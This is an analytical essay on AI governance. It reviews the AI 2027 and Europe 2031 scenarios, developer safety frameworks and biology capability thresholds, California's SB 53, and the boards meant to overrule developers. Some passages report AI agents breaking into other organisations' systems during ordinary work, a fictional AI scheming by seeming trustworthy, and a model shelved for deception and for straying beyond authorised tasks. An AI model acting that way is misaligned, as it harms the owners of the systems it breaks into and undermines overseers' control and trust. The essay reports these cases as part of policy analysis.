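The results for coding conflict. AI 2027 predicted a rise of 13 percentage points on SWE-bench by mid-2025, but the actual rise was 2.5. On METR's measure, progress was on schedule once the authors had corrected an error in their original graph. The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. A plain average gives 75%. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they admit that one long passage described what AI companies were already doing at the time of publication.

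The speed-up of AI research, the step that matters most to the story, fell behind the scenario's forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was close to the one they had originally used for the start of the story. A randomised trial by METR had found that open-source developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic's technical staff later gave a median estimate of a twofold gain in coding, but coding is only part of research. AI has advanced faster in 2026 than it did in 2025, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to the present pace.

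Independent assessments are scarce. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a wider survey of forecasters with the results, but Epoch AI wrote it jointly with the AI Futures Project. The surveyed forecasters made similar mistakes. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue.

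The scenario correctly predicted that governments would take a close interest in AI, but in the United States this happened earlier than in the story and with more conflict. Juijn and colleagues recount how the Pentagon came to rely on Anthropic's models, then declared the company a supply-chain risk when it refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes talk of government stakes in AI companies. The same newsletter reported that President Trump had set up a voluntary system for evaluating frontier models.

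The error about OpenBrain's lead also matters politically, because a company nine months ahead can slow down for a while and stay in front, while one a few weeks ahead loses its place at once. With the shorter lead, a slowdown would need an agreement among rivals or pressure from government much sooner. Even in the slowdown ending, the President has to shut down the AI projects of five competing companies to protect OpenBrain's position.

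Actual AI misbehaviour has also differed from the scenario. In AI 2027, Agent-4 never tries to escape, because it gains more by appearing trustworthy. OpenAI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 while doing ordinary internal work. A government that had prepared only for patient scheming would have been watching for the wrong behaviour.

### What happens in Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* is the work of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, some of whom have advised political leaders or helped to shape European AI law. One of them, Daan Juijn, had commented on a draft of *AI 2027*. They worked mostly in their free time, with limited funding from the Arq Foundation, which employs two of them. They took no money from the AI industry, although some of them have invested in European AI companies. The journalist Tom Chivers turned the scenario into a novella about Caroline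 Dubois, a trade official in Brussels, and her friend Christian Vogt, who runs an AI company in San Francisco.

Europe 2031 begins with Europe holding about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States 80%. France and Germany propose a law that would make critical public services use European AI. In 2027 criminals get hold of a powerful open model, and the organisations that have already switched to weaker European systems can't defend themselves and have to pay ransoms. Two years later the US rations access to its best AI by country, and most of Europe loses half the computing power it rents from American companies. European firms fall behind, an American AI company buys up struggling carmakers to build robots, and rising welfare costs lead to a debt crisis in France and southern Europe.

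In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML, a Dutch company and the only one that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. European leaders can become dependent on the United States, turn to China, or refuse both and risk losing vital supplies from each.

Europe 2031 recommends that Europe gain bargaining power by acquiring things other powers need. It calls for far more investment in data centres, energy and chips, partly with American partners, and for a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. It would let companies adopt AI more freely while supporting the workers it displaces, and it describes robotics and industrial AI as Europe's best remaining chance. Finally, it calls for a positive vision of what AI could do for society, which it leaves for others to write.

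Frederike Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* shares the scenario's urgency and its frustration with EU policy, but regards the scenario as a bet rather than a forecast. Much of the scenario's force comes from ranking countries by their computing power and their models. Europe also has a large, rich market, which AI companies need to recover what they have spent, and it has better relations with Washington and Beijing than they have with each other. If those advantages count for much, the three bad options of 2031 are easier to avoid.

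### What a story adds to a probability, and what it distorts

A forecast that gives AI a 30% chance of automating coding by 2028 may help an official decide how much to worry, but not which documents to review. AI 2027 is more useful for that. In the scenario, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. The agreement covers only external deployment, so the British government knows nothing about the far stronger models that the company is using internally. A real official could check an existing agreement for the same gap. Similarly, a minister who has read Europe 2031 might ask whether a European-only purchasing rule should make an exception for cyber defence.

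The same detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. Europe 2031 includes a ransomware wave, the rationing of AI, the sale of the carmakers, a debt crisis and an ultimatum over ASML. If a reader gives each step a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the whole story is unlikely even though each step seems likely. People who judge a detailed account more probable than one of its own parts commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Europe 2031 makes this mistake more tempting because it opens with nearly a year and a half of real events and then follows the same two characters through invented ones, which are likely to gain some credibility from the real news.

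Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. Juijn and colleagues reply that they never meant to predict the future, and that the exact dates and events are beside the point.

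AI 2027 has the better reply, because it published numbers and then reported where they had been wrong. Its two endings are a weaker safeguard, because they follow the same path until October 2027, whereas foresight calls for several futures that differ from the start. If neither the dates nor the events in Europe 2031 matter, it is hard to know what would count as evidence against it.

### Where the public appears

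The political theorist Hélène Landemore objects to both scenarios on democratic grounds in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She writes that AI 2027 treats the public as people to be protected while elites manage the catastrophe, and that Europe 2031 treats them as "an audience to be mobilized, at best". She argues that both leave out what ordinary people want from AI and offer no way to find out. She would start with a worldwide online consultation.

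The public in AI 2027 has some influence over AI governance. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026, and by the following July 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, "immense public pressure" is one of the two reasons the committee votes to stop and reassess. After that, however, people outside the committee have little say in how it uses the AI. A group of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the rules for the world's most powerful AI. Its members wonder whether those rules should balance everyone's interests, and who "everyone" is, but mostly avoid the question because they have more pressing matters.

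AI 2027 presents this concentration of power as a danger, and some committee members in the story fantasise about taking over the world. Landemore is right about who holds power in the story but wrong if she means that the AI Futures Project approves. Her other complaint is harder to answer, because AI 2027 describes public opinion only as approval or anger, and the tabletop participants it names are AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The prizes let outsiders comment, but only those with the time and knowledge to write a scenario or find a technical mistake.

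Her description fits Europe 2031 more closely. Its citizens lose their jobs, riot and vote for populists, while six heads of government negotiate over ASML. The recommendations give "bottom-up social movements" a role in creating the positive vision, but *Europe 2031* presents that vision as a way to win support for reforms its authors have already chosen. Nobody asks the public to comment on the reforms themselves, which puts its involvement below the first level of the four-level scale of participation. At least one author, Michiel Bakker, seems open to more public participation. Landemore credits him with first raising the idea of a global constitution for AI that most people could accept.

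### Evidence of influence

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, and describes the scenario's effect on AI researchers and the media. That is unusual reach for a small nonprofit, but Axios does not connect this reach with any decision. Kokotajlo had modest expectations when the group followed up in July 2026 with a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. He told Axios that it was right to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

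Europe 2031 caused controversy among EU policymakers within days of its release, ARY News reported in *Europe’s viral doomsday scenario explained* (2026). The scenario came out one day before the Trump administration blocked Anthropic's Fable model, and that timing made its warning about dependence on American AI look timely. If European governments now spend more on computing power, it will be hard to tell whether the scenario or the block persuaded them.

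## Developers' capability thresholds and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer promises to take specific actions if a model reaches specific capabilities. The developer is trying to make these decisions beforehand, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* has to decide what to do about Agent-4 in the middle of a race.

A developer sets a capability threshold for a particular harm, such as a biological attack, and lists the safeguards that go with that threshold. Staff test each new model against the threshold before release. This is one response to the Collingridge dilemma, because the company can decide what it will do about dangerous models without knowing when they will arrive. But the company has most reason to rewrite such a promise when keeping it is expensive, which is also when the promise matters most.

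Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Such frameworks later became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### The four current frameworks

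Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) compares them with the policies of Google DeepMind and Meta and finds that the four companies share a concern with biological, chemical and cyber misuse and with models that escape human control. Anthropic is a partial exception because it tests its models' hacking skills, but none of the four thresholds in its policy is about cyberattacks.

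| Developer and current text | Main risks covered | What the developer must do at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Maintain or extend specified protections and publish its analysis of the risk |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 (15 April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | At "High", have sufficient safeguards before release; at "Critical", have them during development too |
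| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that resist their operators | Protect the model from theft and review the case for its safety before release |
| Meta, *Superintelligence Scaling Framework* 2.1 (October 2026) | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse, plus other catastrophes that its expert workshops identify | Proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

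Developers describe their capability thresholds in words, and the standards their safeguards have to meet are just as open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a catastrophe is unlikely, but concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

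All four companies judge their own compliance, and none needs an outsider's agreement to change its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an internal group advises on releases and on changes to the framework, and the company's leadership decides. How far a board or trust can restrain executives depends on corporate structure.

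### Promises that changed in 2025 and 2026

Developers have used that freedom often, in both directions.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but drops a promise to define the next level's tests before reaching it | Mixed |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk and allows the release of "high risk" models with safeguards | Mostly weaker |
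| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its main security standard to stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and models that might resist shutdown | Stronger |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic makes its promise to pause depend on competitors, and promises regular public risk reports | Mixed |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
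| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a second framework, which covers manipulation again | Stronger |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a risk report, but may show the full text to as few as 200 employees | Mixed |

OpenAI had previously said that it would release nothing above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 text, the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would handle persuasion through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice, included separate risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had chosen to drop this risk, and most likely restored it because the EU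 code names it among those a provider is legally required to assess.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

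Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a promise to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor close to one has good safety measures, and its own are worse. Neither situation is likely to arise often. Leading US companies were at most about two months apart at the end of 2025, and the second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor close to such a model lacks good safety measures. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

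The argument about careless rivals is reasonable, since one company's pause does not stop the others. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up the firm promise before anyone could learn whether a leading company's pause would pressure its rivals or governments.

The changes also brought gains. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk, and commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. Over the two years, it mostly loosened its promises about when it would stop and tightened those about what it would disclose. Its log of changes includes a minor example of the loosening. After finishing a round of tests three days past a three-month deadline in 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months so that staff would not rush (Anthropic,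 2026).

### One threshold, from definition to release

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after judging that it had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. (The lower threshold, CB-1, is about helping people with basic technical training make known weapons.) A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. The model would have to take the team all the way from designing a weapon to spreading it, and the weapon would have to be capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19.

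Anthropic adopted this wording on 26 May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The corresponding threshold in 2025 was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. In its June assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding would almost have been enough to show that the model crossed the 2025 threshold, but it is not enough under the new wording, because helping a specialist team a great deal is different from replacing a specialist.

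The system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, gives the fullest account of how the testing works. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic used automated tests and exercises with people, and the two supported different conclusions.

Mythos 5.1 did very well on most of the automated tests. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts average 0.22, and it passed Anthropic's warning mark on both long virology tasks. In a test of designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. It did poorly on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. However, Anthropic no longer trusts that test and plans to retire it.

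The exercises with people exposed more weaknesses. Biology experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median was 2. In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

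That last result is close to what CB-2 describes, since the model largely made up for missing expertise. Anthropic still judged the threshold uncrossed because the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misreported the findings of papers, and wrote laboratory plans with unrealistic detail. Users who knew the field caught the mistakes, while others carried them forward. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted how much the assessment depends on exercises with people. These are slow to run and hard to repeat, but the automated scores alone would have made the model look much more dangerous.

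Anthropic ran further 16-hour exercises for Mythos 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were.

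Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but he objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have changed the company's mind. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether it would have declared the threshold crossed if the estimate had been 40 working days or the feasibility score 6. Anthropic says that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide the matter. That may be an honest account of the science, but it means that the threshold doesn't bind the company as a number would. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

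The decision affected the safeguards less than the word "threshold" suggests. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of biological request and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It had already extended the protections for Mythos 5 as a precaution, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 records the same step. The protections include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations as they happen), rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic thinks this threshold calls for much stricter security, which it lists among its recommendations to the industry.

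Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biological and cyber safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. The safeguards can change after release. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85% because they were stopping harmless requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology.

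METR (2026), an outside tester, also examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In a separate report, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic should therefore have declared its threshold for automated research crossed. However, Anthropic's definition requires the pace of AI progress as a whole to double, and doubling researchers' output would not necessarily do that. In July, the company had also specified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

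### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Anthropic's evidence on biology comes from written plans and computer tests. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead had 153 novices work in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for the main steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned the novices to work with either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone, in a trial much like the one in the opening example about a biological weapon.

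Access to a model made no significant difference. About 5.2% of the people with a model completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without one. By then, leading models were outscoring expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. Good written answers were evidently not enough to make beginners competent in the laboratory, where they also need manual skill and the ability to recognise when something has gone wrong.

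The result is less reassuring than it looks. Only four or five people in each group completed the tasks, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of estimates included no benefit. The trial also bears on CB-1, which is about people with little training, and provides almost no evidence about a well-funded team with PhDs.

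Laboratory trials are also slow. The participants worked from June to August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and by November Anthropic was releasing Mythos 5.2. The trial is the best evidence available about novices, but it describes models that developers have since replaced. Companies therefore must rely on faster tests that they know are less realistic. Anthropic treats its recent models as if they had crossed CB-1 because it can't rule this out. If they haven't, the harm falls mainly on researchers whose harmless questions the classifiers block. Wrongly assuming that the models were below the threshold would do much more harm.

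### What California's SB 53 requires

California made some of these practices compulsory with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must publish any materially changed version within 30 days and explain the changes. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

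Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
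- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably fits none of SB 53's categories of reportable incident. Nobody was hurt, and on the published facts the agent broke into someone else's system without deceiving OpenAI about it. If the reporting duty had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. The report would have gone to officials in California, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell the victim.

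The law also lets companies decide what to promise. A developer can lower its own standards as long as it publishes and explains the change, and it complies with the law if it follows its framework, even an inadequate one. The legally binding framework may also be separate from the developer's better-known safety policy. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the same purpose. The voluntary and compliance documents overlap, since Anthropic's compliance framework has a tier corresponding to CB-2. Singhal adds that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

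### Singhal's case that frameworks provide security and not safety

Singhal, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues from four premises that both the frameworks and the laws built on them use the wrong word.

1. Safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and the current values of society determine what is tolerable. He takes this from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international standard on how to write safety standards.
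2. Safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who use it and the misuse that designers could foresee. No single component is safe by itself. This is the position of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.
3. Security, as computer scientists commonly define it, means enforcing a policy. The owner of a system divides its possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and security mechanisms keep it out of the second group.
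4. Developers write the thresholds in their frameworks, test mainly what the model can do and how well they have contained it, and decide for themselves whether the result is good enough.

The frameworks therefore deliver security. They may reduce real danger, but a company can fully satisfy its own framework while the risk to society remains higher than society would accept. Singhal compares this to a gun in a locked safe. The gun is secure because only its owner can reach it, but a society's safety from guns depends on the law and on the training and customs of the people who hold them. He uses the term "conscience fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a system is safe because its most visible part has been trained to behave well.

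Singhal also gives the best objection to his own argument. Frameworks already cover the risks of deployment and the harm that remains after safeguards, and they assign responsibility to named people inside the company. Assessment also has to start from capabilities, because nobody can judge how dangerous a model is in the world without knowing what it can do. Singhal accepts that starting point but objects that the company whose conduct is in question ultimately decides which risks are tolerable. He makes no claim about how well the frameworks work, which he regards as a separate, empirical question.

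The fourth premise contains two charges of unequal strength. The first, that frameworks cover only the model and its perimeter, was fairer in 2023 than it is now. Anthropic's risk reports must cover the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and weigh it against benefits to the world. Anthropic also runs exercises to study what teams of people achieve with a model. Such exercises still leave out much of the system, including hospitals, DNA suppliers and the police, over which a developer has little control.

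The second charge, that developers set the standard for themselves, holds for all four companies. Meta, for example, promises to keep catastrophic risks within acceptable levels but decides for itself what is acceptable. Anthropic partly agrees with Singhal on this point, writing that third parties with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best judges of whether a safety argument is adequate. Calling the present arrangement "security" makes it harder for a company to present compliance with its own policy as proof that the public is safe, although developers still set the standard.

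### How a public could set a tolerable risk

There are precedents outside AI for consulting the public on risk limits. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published proposed limits on tolerable risk in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. For a member of the public living near a large industrial plant, the upper limit was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. Experts drafted the figure and officials adopted it, so the public was only consulted, but people could see and dispute the figure before it took effect.

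A similar limit for AI would be much harder to check. Suppose a citizens' panel decided that AI models may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack as deadly as COVID-19. Suppose also that 50 people a year would attempt one and that safeguards deny help to 95% of them. Models would then help 2.5 people a year, and could raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.0001 ÷ 2.5 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. A trial with 153 people could not reliably detect even an increase of one percentage point, which is 250 times that limit. The number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards are also guesses.

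This is a good reason for developers to describe thresholds in words, but not for them to choose the words alone. A panel doesn't need a precise probability to judge whether a model that saves a weapons team 15 days of work is acceptable, or how much inconvenience to biologists a given precaution justifies. Anthropic made a decision about tolerable risk when it removed most of Fable 5's biology blocks, which benefited researchers and left everyone else to bear whatever risk the change added.

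None of the four frameworks gives the public such a decision. Meta invites outside specialists to its workshops, OpenAI has a procedure for input from external experts, and Anthropic plans to let outside reviewers publish their disagreements. On the four-step scale of participation, these experts are consulted or at best included, and people without expertise have no formal role. SB 53 comes closest to setting a public standard. In it, elected legislators defined a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but they did not specify how likely such an event may be before a company has to stop.

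## Who can overrule a developer

Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, so they face what economists call a credible commitment problem. Managers who promise to stop can cancel the promise once stopping becomes expensive. Rivals and governments know this beforehand, so they have little reason to rely on the promise. Governments have a similar problem with interest rates, because ministers who promise low inflation are tempted to cut rates before an election. Many governments have therefore let unelected central bankers set rates.

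For AI, the equivalent is to let someone who gains less from continuing decide whether to stop. That person must also hear about the danger in time and be hard for the company to dismiss.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, in which a nonprofit board controlled the business and owed its duty to a charitable mission. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors were within their legal rights, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Five days later, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The dispute wasn't about stopping a particular model, so it is an imperfect test of whether a board could do that. But it did show that staff can undermine a board's legal power by threatening to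 work elsewhere. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the episode also set off the restructuring that OpenAI completed in 2025.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep that balance. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trustees have no financial interest in the company. They hold a single special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

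Four of the Trust's five seats are filled, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. None made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good-governance body rather than a safety body. The trustees choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic, which gives the company, but not the affected public, a say in who oversees it.

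The trustees gained control of the board slowly. At first they could elect one of five directors, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how this would rise to two and then three. Their appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board, and remained one for about a month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, worked out who held each of the seven seats. One of the Trust's four directors resigned in May, and by early October the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei would have won any vote that split along those lines.

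Even with a full board, the trustees have only indirect influence over a model. They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and hope that the new ones acted in time. Anthropic does have to warn the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

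The lawyers who described the Trust in 2023 wrote that a supermajority of stockholders could amend its powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic confirming that this doesn't require the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement when that piece was written, so outsiders couldn't check how large the supermajority had to be.

Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 added a second centre of power. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which gives them 50.1% of the votes on general matters and lets them elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The share lapses if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

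The founders' share protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits, but it doesn't bind the founders. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave them about $4 billion each. They may care more about safety than an ordinary investor would, but they also have a great deal to gain from continuing to develop AI.

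### OpenAI after its restructuring

OpenAI originally wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could resist because they are responsible for protecting charitable assets. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced the outcome after a review of more than a year. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business, which became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI also accepted a series of conditions:

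- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission. The agreement signed with the California Department of Justice (2025) forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a release.
- At least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* gives the deadline as one year after the restructuring.
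- The foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its governance rights. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, they can go to court if a dispute arises.

On paper, this committee is stronger than Anthropic's Trust because it can stop a model directly. The rule about the mission also lets a cautious director delay a profitable model without having to justify the cost to shareholders.

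The overlap between the two boards weakens the foundation's control. Only two of its directors must be independent of the company, so most of them can also sit on the board they supervise. The foundation also received about a quarter of the company's stock, so its charitable budget grows when the company does well. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal is arguably an exception, although it lasted only five days.

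| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | Up to five trustees with no financial stake | Directors, most of whom may also sit on the company's board |
| Which company directors it chooses | A majority | All |
| What it can do about a release | Persuade or replace directors | Stop it, through the safety committee |
| Who could weaken it | A supermajority of shareholders; founders and employees together | OpenAI, after notice to two attorneys general, who can go to court |

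The two attorneys general are the only people in either arrangement whom voters elect, and Anthropic has no equivalent because it was never a charity. OpenAI changed its plan after they objected, which is the best evidence that outside pressure changed a company's design. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the deal, counts 20 concessions and calls the result "a substantial improvement", though still contrary to the charitable mission. However, the conditions mainly protect the structure. They would help an attorney general challenge an attempt to abolish the safety committee, but not judge whether the committee was right to approve a model.

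### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped or delayed its own work several times in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused much of its model development for two weeks, the journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported. In August, the company could not rule out that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

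Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

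This is good evidence that a safety test can change a release date, since the company had an earlier plan and gave a reason for abandoning it. It is much weaker evidence for OpenAI's new structure. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it isn't clear whether the foundation's committee ordered the delay, approved it or merely heard about it. If the company's leadership decided, as OpenAI's framework provides, the same executives could have released the model. A case in which the committee blocked a release that executives wanted would be far stronger evidence.

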